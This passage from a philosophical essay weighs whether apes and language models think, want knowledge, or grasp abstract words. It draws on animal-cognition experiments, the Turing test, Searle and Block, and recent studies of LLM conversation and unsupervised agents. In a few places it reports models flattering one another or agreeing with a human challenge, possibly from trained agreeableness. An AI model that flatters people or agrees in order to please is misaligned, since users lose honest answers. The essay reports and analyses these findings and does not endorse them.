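What happened next favours George, however. He started asking as soon as he had the means. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign often invent gestures of their own, and Susan Goldin-Meadow has found that they use them to comment on things and talk about what is absent, as well as to make requests. They do this with nobody to copy. (Talk may still be necessary for some concepts. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported in 2011 that four Nicaraguan adults who had only such homemade gestures could not reliably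 match numbers of objects above three.)

So the urge to tell and ask seems real, at least in humans, and very hard to suppress. An untrained ape's silence is therefore weak evidence, as Ildefonso's was before he met Schaller. The silence of an ape that has had a keyboard for years is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether the ape has realised, as Ildefonso did, that things have names. An ape that had learned to press symbols without realising this would still lack the means to ask, whatever it was thinking.

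### Chimpanzees that change their minds

If apes think without talking about it, some other behaviour should show it. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. Each animal had to find food hidden in one of two or three containers. It got one clue, then another, and could change its choice. *The evolution of rationality* (Krywko, 2025) describes the experiments one by one. The right-hand column of the table contains explanations George could give.

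| Clues | What the chimpanzees usually did | Explanation without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (such as crumbs) for one container, then strong (such as rattling) for another | Switched | Rattling has gone with food more reliably than crumbs have |
| The strong clue first, then the weak one | Kept their choice | As above |
| Rattling in one container, food visible in another, no clue about a third; then the experimenters removed the one with visible food | Chose the one that had rattled | The strongest expectation has gone, and the next strongest takes over |
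| The same rattling again | Were no more likely to choose that container | A repeated sound arouses no new expectation |
| Rattling in one container, a trail of peanuts to another, then a stone came out of the first | Switched to the other | The ape had pictured food making the noise, and now pictures a stone making it |

Jan Engelmann, who led the work with Schleihauf, told Krywko that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases. He thinks many other species would pass the first two experiments but expects only chimpanzees, and perhaps bonobos, to manage the last two.

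A chimpanzee might avoid a container that had produced a stone just because finding a stone is disappointing. If so, a stone wrapped in thick cloth, which couldn't have rattled, should put it off just as much. If the chimpanzee connects the stone with the noise, it has stopped treating the noise as a sign of food, which is quite close to seeing that a reason was bad. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that this shows awareness of why one holds a belief. Christopher Krupenye, who wasn't involved, agrees in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that some reflection is happening, but says it might be mainly in pictures.

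Krupenye's suggestion is roughly what George would say, that the chimpanzee deals with this noise, this stone and this container, and never has to grasp anything about noises in general. The behaviour fits George's position, but it is a problem for Aquinas's view that people compare individual cases while other animals rely on instinct, because these chimpanzees compared individual clues. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes that got conflicting clues of equal strength looked again, starting with the place they had believed in first, which is hard to call instinct.

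Pretence raises a similar problem. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether Kanzi could follow make-believe. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked him where the juice was. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, he pointed to the correct cup 68 per cent of the time, without any reward or hint that he was right. With a pretend grape, the figure was 68.9 per cent. When he could choose between pretend juice and real juice, he took the real juice 77.8 per cent of the time, so he probably didn't believe the empty cups held juice.

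George had already cited a 1998 book in which Savage-Rumbaugh says that Kanzi liked to pretend to eat, hide and hand out food, which George attributes to a surprising amount of imagination. The new experiment makes these anecdotes more credible but doesn't change her explanation, because imagining juice in a particular cup is still thinking in images. The psychologist Paul Harris cautioned in Live Science that following someone else's pretence falls well short of what two-year-olds do when they start their own.

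A test based on conversation would not detect the apes' ability to weigh evidence. If weighing evidence is enough to count as thinking, such a test would wrongly fail them. If thinking requires grasping universals, these experiments don't show whether the apes can think.

Wordless tests can also fail creatures that do understand, because boxes and screens replace the irrelevant difficulties of language with others. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, gave 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs a task in which one informant reliably indicated where a reward was and another didn't, and then the informants switched behaviour. A creature that reflected on its reasons should have changed its trust selectively. None of the three groups did, though the children were about two and a half, an age at which most children already ask questions.

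### Turing's game

The opposite problem is a false pass, and most of the arguments about it began with machines. In 1950 Alan Turing tried to avoid defining thinking. He called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion, and suggested asking instead how well a machine could play a game.

In the game that Adler bet on, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing. The person tries to help her identify them correctly, and the machine has to make her mistake it for the person. She would be right half the time by guessing, so the machine has to succeed over many games. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

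Programs have since passed that mark, though later than he expected. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators converse for five minutes with a person and a program at once. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, interrogators took it for the person 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was roughly half as high. The instruction can hardly have doubled the model's understanding, so the game also measures how well a player impersonates somebody.

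The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes a similar point with an imaginary machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. It would lose as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. This doesn't count against Turing, because he claimed only that success would be a good reason to credit a machine with intelligence, not that an intelligent machine would have to succeed.

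The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by a chance fall of symbols. Turing answered with an imagined oral examination. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the machine's sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as parroting. If Jefferson did, he would have no better reason to believe that other people think, since he had never felt their thoughts either.

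### Evidence, or the thing itself?

Turing's answer may mean that talking like this is good evidence of understanding, as spots are evidence of measles. Or it may mean that understanding is just the ability to talk like this. In that case, asking whether a perfect talker really understands would be like asking whether someone who swims perfectly well can really swim.

The difference matters because a single imaginary counterexample can refute the claim about what understanding is, but not the claim that behaviour is evidence of it. In the same way, spots are good evidence of measles even though someone could paint them on.

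Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a counterexample to the view that sensible conversation is enough for intelligence. He imagines an hour-long test in which an interrogator and a machine converse by typing. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large enough team could, in principle, list them all and store in the machine every one in which its side makes sense. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it. It would talk as sensibly as the people who wrote its lines, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster.

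The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine, and a rough calculation supports this. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so each new letter is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. If the interrogator types 500 letters, or less than a hundred words, there are roughly 2^500 (about 10^150) sensible things she might have typed. The machine needs a stored answer for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

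Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice, but rightly said that this didn't matter to his argument, which attacked a claim about what intelligence is. Conversation can still be evidence of intelligence, though, since no machine anyone actually meets can be talking the way his does. Shieber (2004) describes a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that the test also require the program to be small for what it can do. This is a sensible addition, though the tester would then have to know something about the machine besides what it says.

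John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives a counterexample that doesn't depend on an enormous list. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it. The rules tell him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by shape. Suppose the story is about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes out the characters for "no". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a restaurant, or even that it is a story. A computer running a program would only be following rules like these, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

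Many critics reply that Searle is only part of the system, like one region of a brain, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that if he memorised the rule book and worked outdoors, he would be the entire system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks because Searle can't report everything that is going on in him. Something he has memorised keeps track of the fact that the customer left hungry, since the Chinese answers depend on it, but he can't report that fact in English. His sincere statement that he understands nothing therefore settles only what the English speaker understands. The thought experiment doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands, although that remains possible.

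Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to hamburgers. Searle said the cameras would only give him more symbols to process. George would partly agree with the robot's designers, because she thinks words need a connection to something imaginable. But she would want the robot to imagine hamburgers, and cameras don't give it that ability.

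One objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that we know other people understand only from what they do. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. Even if he is right about the room, a stranger's good answers in Chinese may still be excellent evidence that she understands the language.

### What a pass would have to involve

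The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. He used Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks under the oak. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is up the oak. Davidson asks whether it also believes that the cat is up the oldest tree in sight, or up the tree it climbed last time, given that the oak is both. We can't tell from anything the dog does, and Davidson doubted that there was any fact to find.

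Davidson's main argument starts from the claim that a creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised, in the sense of realising that it was wrong. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty realises that his belief was false. To realise this, he needs the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false whatever he happens to think. Davidson held that creatures get this idea by communicating with one another about the same things, because otherwise they could not compare their different responses to one world.

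On this view a wordless creature can't be a false fail, because it has no beliefs. But the step from surprise to language is the weakest one in the argument. Talking is clearly one way to learn that one can be wrong, but Davidson gives much less reason to think it is the only way. A chimpanzee that abandons the rattling box when it sees the stone seems to have learned something like this without talking. Davidson could say that the chimpanzee merely changed what it was disposed to do, but then he would have to explain what Ildefonso was doing during his 27 years without language.

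Robert Brandom also ties concepts to language, but he emphasises reasons more. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later books, he considers a parrot trained to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but iron also rusts reliably in the wet, and nobody thinks iron classifies its surroundings. A person who says "that's red" is committed to the thing being coloured and not green. She can give a reason, such as that it is scarlet, and others can hold her to what she has said. For Brandom, having the concept means knowing what such a claim implies, what it rules out and what supports it, and so being able to take part in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons.

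This fits the difference between the girl who says "that's not fair" and a monkey that throws away cucumber. Brandom's standard is close to the criterion that George set aside as too demanding, and both would exclude infants. Schleihauf draws nearly the same line between chimpanzees and people, telling Scientific American that we give and ask for reasons. But Block's machine would play the game of giving and asking for reasons flawlessly. Its conversations all make sense, so it never contradicts itself and always has a reason ready. If having concepts consists in making the right moves in this game, the machine has them. Anyone who denies that it does must hold that how it arrives at its moves matters too.

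For Thomists, an inference from behaviour to the intellect has two stages. Speech is evidence of an act of understanding, and the act is evidence of a power to perform it. The power can exist when the act doesn't occur, as in a sleeping person or the chef without ingredients, so Thomists expect some false fails. False passes arise when speech comes from somebody else's act of understanding. For example, a brilliant argument in a letter is the work of the writer, not the paper. Block's machine is like a vast collection of letters, and a Thomist can explain what is wrong with it more easily than Brandom can. But a Thomist still needs a way to tell whether the understanding behind some words belongs to the creature that produced them, and the words may not show that.

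### When is the lower explanation the better one?

To avoid crediting a creature with understanding it lacks, people use a rule that Adler traced to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. Morgan's version, from 1894, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental power if a lower one would do. Morgan had watched his own terrier, Tony, learn to open a garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Tony first lifted the latch by chance, while sticking his head through the railings to look at the road, and then took weeks to do it efficiently. A visitor who saw only the result would have thought Tony understood latches.

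Morgan based his rule on evolution, in which lower powers appear before higher ones and without them. People often defend the rule as a preference for simplicity, but Morgan saw that the simplest explanation is often to credit a dog with human reasoning, since we only have to imagine ourselves in its place. In 1903 he added that the rule doesn't apply where we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher power, which is why people don't apply it to a friend's small talk.

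The rule guards against false passes by accepting more false fails. That may be the right choice for a scientist who doesn't want to publish a mistake, but it doesn't make the lower explanation more likely. Sometimes the data don't favour either explanation. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of twelve apes succeeded at first, and a few more did after small changes to the procedure. The original set-up may have hidden an ability, or the apes may have learned a trick, which would be the lower explanation.

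It can also be unclear which explanation is lower. Daniel Povinelli, who ran the experiment with the weighted block, suggested in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi may only have noticed which cup the researcher hadn't touched. That is simpler than following a pretence. Juan Carlos Gómez suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026) that Kanzi, having to choose between two apparently empty cups, picked the one nobody had tipped out in case there was something in it. This explanation replaces pretence with inference, because "not that one, so perhaps this one" is reasoning by elimination. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, count a version of such reasoning as solving a problem in logic.

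Povinelli and Ty Henley make a more general objection in *More rope tricks reveal why more task variants will never lead to strong inferences* (2020). They argue that running more versions of a task can't show whether chimpanzees understand causes, because whatever an animal could do by grasping weight as such, it could also do by responding to how heavy things look and feel. This objection has some merit for any single task. But if applied without limit, it would also rule out evidence of thought in people, because a long enough list of links between situations and responses can match any behaviour.

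Block's machine is such a list. An associative explanation turns into one when it adds a separate link for each thing a creature says, and it fails when the list is too long for the creature to have learned. A five-year-old has heard some tens of millions of words, too few for her to have learned a separate response to each sensible remark somebody might make to her. An explanation that needs a response for each is therefore no longer the lower explanation, or even a possible one. Links general enough to cover new remarks would avoid this problem, but they would have to do much of what concepts do.

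The rule still favours association for the signing apes, because they have produced few remarks that need explaining and a few links can explain them. The belief-revision experiments are less clear. Differences in how strongly a clue suggests food explain the first three results in the table well enough, but explaining the repeated rattle requires a further assumption, and explaining the stone requires another. The chimpanzees' responses to conflicting clues fitted Schleihauf and colleagues' single formal model of how a rational creature should weigh evidence. If somebody who prefers association can correctly predict what a chimpanzee will do with the stone in the cloth, we should accept the lower explanation. But the rule gives no reason to prefer an explanation that fits each result only by adding a link afterwards.

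## Do language models converse for the sake of knowledge?

A few learned links can explain most of what signing apes have produced, but not the output of a language model such as GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, which will discuss figs, leases or coffee cans in whole paragraphs for as long as a user wants. But George's conversation test has two criteria, connection and motive, and a model could meet one without the other.

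### Keeping to the subject

Language models easily meet George's lenient standard for connection. Researchers have since given them the harder task of combining information from several turns of conversation.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split tasks from existing tests into pieces. A second model, playing the user, gave out one piece at a time. The first message in one task asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting would give three hours. After that message it should give five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

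They tried this on 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six kinds of task such as arithmetic, code and summaries. Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces, by 39 per cent on average. Models that got the same pieces in a single list did about 95 per cent as well as with the original text, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop. The models' consistency fell much more than the quality of their best attempts, and a good run and a bad run on the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on the guesses.

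None of this breaks George's rule about connection, because a model that still says "three hours" after hearing about the melting is talking about the same snowballs. People also cling to their first answers, but the experiment doesn't show how often, since it had no human participants. Still, the friend who explained how she knew about the woman in the supermarket was dealing with an assumption in what she had already said. A speaker who does that badly is following the subject only loosely.

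Mistakes made earlier in a conversation also seem to keep affecting a model's later answers. When the user repeated all the information in one final message, GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 93.0 when it got the full task with no earlier conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 19.3 points out of 100 when the information came in pieces. Two 2026 models lost less, with Grok 4.5 down 16.4 points and GPT-5.6 Luna down 13.7.

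The team then went back over nearly 3,000 of these conversations, replaced everything the model had said before its final answer with the word "Acknowledged", and had it answer again. The average score rose slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, so the models' own remarks had on average done slightly more harm than good. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half of the failures became successes, and about one success in seven became a failure. In the supermarket exchange, by contrast, the listener's question brought out the point about the mixed brands, which "Acknowledged" would not have done. The comparison is a little unfair, since the user in these tasks was going to reveal everything anyway. However, removing the models' remarks made the results worse for writing code, and for one of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2.

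Conversations with more realistic users give mixed results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 two turns later, though the follow-up questions may be harder. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which varies the length and state of the conversation, GPT-5's performance was nearly stable, while smaller open models deteriorated much more.

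Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from models misunderstanding what users intend rather than from a lack of ability. This fits the snowball example quite well. The model treats the opening message as a request for an answer, but the user is still explaining the problem. Someone who noticed this would ask how fast Jay can make snowballs.

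### Why does a model ask?

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) lists what a language model would have to do to convince an expert that it is intelligent, including asking questions. He accepts that some models seem to do this, but says it isn't clear whether the questions come from real curiosity or are only a polite and statistically likely way to continue.

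A language model may ask a question because it can't do its task without the answer, or because its training rewarded asking. George's standard for motive requires a question that neither reason explains.

In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave models problems with one fact missing and had them choose which question to ask. The best models did very well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. The test required models to choose a question, but in ordinary use they often don't ask at all, whereas Lana the chimpanzee asked for the names she needed. Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared records of people talking with each other and with models, and reported in 2025 that the models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request.

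Training probably explains much of this reluctance. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi pointed out in 2024 that developers usually have people rate single replies, and a reply that only asks a question looks less useful than one that answers. They instead rated replies by how the conversation would turn out a turn later, and models trained on these ratings learned to ask when a request was ambiguous. *CollabLLM* (Shirley Wu and colleagues, 2025) similarly rewarded a model for replies that helped the rest of the conversation, and the model asked questions more readily.

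So developers can raise or lower the number of questions models ask by changing what they reward. George explained Alex the parrot's questions in much the same way. The number of questions is therefore nearly useless as evidence of whether models wish to know. But the effect of rewards doesn't prove that they have no such wish, because children also ask for reasons more often where adults welcome it.

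In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how it trains them to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit the intended character, and further training makes replies like the best ones more likely. In Alex's case, George had to guess that approval lay behind the questions, whereas Anthropic has published its procedure. Because the ranking is based only on the words of the replies, a model could satisfy it either by becoming curious or by just sounding curious.

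Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at what a model investigates instead of what it says about itself. Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson (2025) had models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most models discovered less than human players did, but OpenAI's o1 discovered more. Most models mainly tried whatever they were least certain about, whereas people also favoured elements that would open up many further combinations. The game makes discovery the goal, though, so o1's success shows that it explores well when given that task, but not what it would do without one.

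### Two copies in conversation

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes letting two copies of the model converse without a set task. The researchers told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most had moved on to cosmic unity, sometimes in Sanskrit or emoji, or had started sending blank messages.

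Early in these conversations, the copies seem to converse for the sake of knowledge. They kept to one subject, with no practical use in sight, and the researchers described them as curious. But Anthropic had trained the model to have a curious character, so habit explains the tone. The copies could also have been seeking approval, because each praised the other.

The later part of the conversation is harder to reconcile with a wish to know. Somebody who wanted to find out whether she was conscious would sooner or later raise an objection, or be annoyed at getting nowhere. The copies agreed with each other more and more while saying less and less. By the end, their conversation was closer to Malinowski's phatic communion than to inquiry. Anthropic reported that it hadn't trained the model to do this. One possible explanation is that each reply was slightly warmer than the last, and there was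 no user to interrupt with a task.

The experiment also gave the models little chance to pass. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so they start with the same information and neither has any news to tell the other. They could have reasoned together, as a person does when thinking aloud, but they couldn't have had the conversation about the supermarket, where one friend had been there and the other hadn't.

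### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In 2024 Carchidi argued that a language model is bound to its inputs and won't start a conversation on its own. Since then, developers have increasingly run models as agents, where a program calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools. An agent can send someone a message without anyone asking it to.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran each of six models three times as an agent with no task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the agent left itself a note to read in the next. It could also store memories and write to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

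| Model | What the three runs did | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Projects, all three times | 2.3 |
| o3 | Projects, all three times | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Philosophy about its own nature, all three times | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Philosophy once, experiments on itself twice | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Philosophy twice, experiments on itself once | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | One of each | 2.0 |

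One of the Gemini agents came closest to inquiry. It asked whether it could predict its own behaviour, and predicted that it would start the next cycle by writing to the operator. Instead, it started by reading its notes. It recorded the failed prediction, looked for a reason, and planned a new experiment. Nothing practical depended on the result. However, in the new experiment it would predict only whether it would begin with its own memory or with a message, which is much easier to get right.

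A Claude Opus 4.1 agent connected its situation with Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. When the operator challenged this, the agent agreed that it tended to make attractive connections rather than rigorous ones, and turned to scientific theories. A person who wanted to get it right might respond this way, but so might an assistant trained to be agreeable.

George would want to know what the agents had been told. Szeider's prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. An agent that explored was therefore following instructions, even though it picked the subject. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human writing. Their regularity doesn't show whether the agents were seeking knowledge, because people also have stable interests, and an engineer may well build something every free afternoon.

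The o3 agents hardly ever wrote to the operator, their only source of new information, and this seems more informative than what they did do. One agent invented a way of solving routing problems, based on how ants lay trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it imagined the run and predicted that its method would do well. It usefully found four mistakes in the program while doing this, but somebody who wanted to know whether the method worked would surely have asked for a way to run the test. According to Szeider, no agent in any of the 18 runs asked for abilities it lacked.

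This silence also has other explanations. Developers may well train models, for safety, not to ask for more powers, and ten cycles is a short time. Still, it is strange for an inquirer never to try to find the answer.

### A network of agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents write posts and comment on them. It is much larger than Szeider's experiment but less controlled. People can install it on agents that run on their own computers, so the agents use various models, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents.

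Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 85.6 per cent of the threads with any comments, nobody ever replied to a comment. In 91.4 per cent, the author of the post never wrote anything further. On Reddit, a similar site for people, authors take part in only about 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads, so plenty of humans also post and leave. But even this is roughly four times the rate on Moltbook. (The researchers' method of collection missed some of the deeper replies, so the threads may be a little less flat than they look.)

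The comments that did arrive mostly failed to develop the subject. The team used a program trained on human debates to classify how the most active agents' comments related to the posts above them. Nearly two thirds did not support, disagree with or rephrase the post. A comment can be relevant without doing any of these, as the question about the woman in the supermarket was, but according to *Interaction Theater* (2026), 65 per cent of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post they appeared under. Later comments also added less, and by the thirtieth as little as a tenth of the content was new. Most of these remarks did not answer one another, so they would fail George's mark for connection, which the same kinds of model meet easily when a person is talking to them.

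The instructions partly explain this difference. Every half hour or so, an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, looking at recent posts and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Agents mostly ignored the platform's encouragement to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step on the checklist. The checklist can therefore explain the commenting without any wish to share knowledge or even a liking for attention, and an agent that comments only because it is told to isn't making conversation.

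Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Moltbook's agents keep no lasting memory between sessions, which makes it hard to come back for an answer, so Moltbook is weak evidence about what models could do. It still illustrates well why George asks for a motive as well as words. Posts containing questions got more responses than posts without them, but in most threads the agent that had posted never followed up on the replies.

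### What is it to want to know?

Whether a language model could have the right motive depends partly on what wanting is. In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy it if one's beliefs were true. On this view, a system wants to know how fast Jay makes snowballs if it is organised to look for the answer, try another way when one fails, and stop when it finds out, even if it feels nothing. An agent that searches the web to finish a report already wants answers in this sense, though only as a means to finishing the report.

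Engineers have built programs that seek information with no further goal. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained game-playing programs (not language models) by rewarding them only for encountering things they couldn't predict. The programs got surprisingly far in many games. But when the researchers put a television with random pictures in a maze and let the program change the channel, it made much slower progress through the maze, because the pictures stayed unpredictable. A child would get bored with the television, presumably because there is nothing in it to understand. So a system can be built to seek what is new without seeking knowledge.

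Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, defended a view on which feeling matters more than action. In *Mental Reality* (1994) he imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain, but can't do anything about either, or even try. If such creatures are possible, one can want something without any disposition to act. Wanting would then have to consist of something like their hope and disappointment.

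On this view, nobody could establish from a transcript that a model wants to know. Asking the model doesn't help. After his experiment, Szeider had each model rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (something like a human's), based both on records of its own runs and on records of the other models' runs presented as its own. Grok 4 gave itself 1 based on its own runs and an average of 9.3 based on Claude Sonnet 4's. Its answers depended on the text in front of it, so they are weak evidence of what, if anything, it felt.

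However, George's test doesn't require the creature to feel a longing for knowledge. The test uses motive to rule out association, so it is enough that the creature acts to gain knowledge and that no reward explains why. A Thomist also has little reason to insist on the feeling, since Aquinas held that passions require a body and that angels therefore have a will but no passions.

A Thomist would be more likely to ask whose aim it is. In Aquinas's example, an arrow flies towards its target because an archer aimed it, not because the arrow has a goal. On Moltbook, the archer is clearly whoever wrote the checklist. For the two copies of Claude Opus 4, it is plausibly the company that trained them to be curious. The comparison works less well for more flexible agents, because an arrow can't correct its course after missing.

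### What would count

Suppose an agent matching invoices to orders for a firm notices that one supplier sends all its invoices on Tuesdays. The task doesn't depend on this, nobody has told the agent to explore, and its developers never rewarded it for idle questions. It asks a clerk why. The clerk warmly replies that this is a great question and that the agent is doing excellent work, but doesn't answer it.

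If the agent asked to get approval or out of habit, it should now be ready to move on to the next oddity. But suppose it asks again, as children do after an empty answer, then tries somebody in accounts who is more likely to know, and stops when it hears that the supplier's bookkeeper comes in only one day a week. Neither approval nor habit explains that pattern well. Nothing in Szeider's runs or in the studies of Moltbook comes close to it.

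A single case could still be chance, as Washoe's "water bird" could have been. But if an agent did this week after week, about different things, and told a colleague about the bookkeeper when the colleague wondered aloud about the Tuesdays, we would have as much reason to attribute George's motive to the agent as to the two friends discussing the coffee cans.

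## Do language models grasp justice, soul and rights, or only use the words?

George's test with words for things that cannot be sensed, such as "soul" and "rights", doesn't depend on motive, so a language model with no wish to know anything could still pass it. On the lenient reading, where a sentence only has to make sense, models pass easily. They also do what George said would win animals their rights, since anyone can get a chatbot to argue that chimpanzees should have a right not to be locked up, and to answer objections.

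The girl who complained that her teacher was unfair used the word sensibly, applied it to a new kind of case, drew inferences from it and accepted a correction. She could also have joined a dispute about what counts as unfair. A language model can produce a transcript that contains all of this. But users mostly ask about cases that people have discussed many times, and researchers who chose their cases more carefully got less consistent answers from models.

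### What text carries and what it leaves out

An ape can learn a sign for bananas more easily than one for souls, because its trainer can hold up a banana. Language models seem to have nearly the opposite difficulty. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four early models rated some 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, don't concern any particular sense. Six concern how much people experience the thing by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and the other five concern how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

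The models at first replied that they had no body to experience anything with, so the researchers asked them how much human beings experience each thing. Because people also disagree about such ratings, the table counts the features on which the researchers found no evidence that a model and a person agreed less than two people do.

| Model | Features not tied to a sense (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Features of bodily action (of 5) |
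|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and it improved over GPT-3.5 most on features related to sight, so the images probably helped. But Gemini also learned from images and still did not match people on any of the sensory features.

The models fell short mainly on the sensory and bodily features of whatever word they were rating. This doesn't show that they understand "justice" better than "flower", because the study compares features, and people and models rated both words on all eighteen. When the team sorted the words from abstract to concrete, they found no clear sign that models did better at either end.

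Still, George's reason for choosing words like "soul" doesn't apply to text-only models. Such a model can't sense bananas or souls, so it learns both words from the text around them, and people have written a great deal about souls. Words for what cannot be sensed therefore don't pose the special obstacle for it that they do for a creature that learns from things.

Ratings are also weaker evidence about the rater than they seem. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and bodily ratings of words. They measured how closely its arrangement of 1,572 test words by those features matched the human one, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The score rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the score for English words to 0.58. The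 model had learned more about what people report without sensing anything new, much as a person born blind learns that bananas are yellow. Similarly, a model that rates "torture" as very unpleasant may know only that people speak of it with horror.

### What comes to mind

People and language models seem to associate different things with the word "justice". In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a task that psychologists had already given to people. The models had to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and bodily experience, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words.

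Compared with people, the models gave many more word associations and far fewer feelings. The researchers also checked whether nouns that drew a particular kind of response from people, such as feelings, drew the same kind from the models. The best model's responses correlated with people's at 0.37, whereas those of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

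When the researchers instead asked the models how strongly they connected nouns with named dimensions such as emotion or morality, the best correlation was 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. So the models have much of the information but don't include it unprompted. Part of the difference may be style, since developers train models to answer like a helpful reference book.

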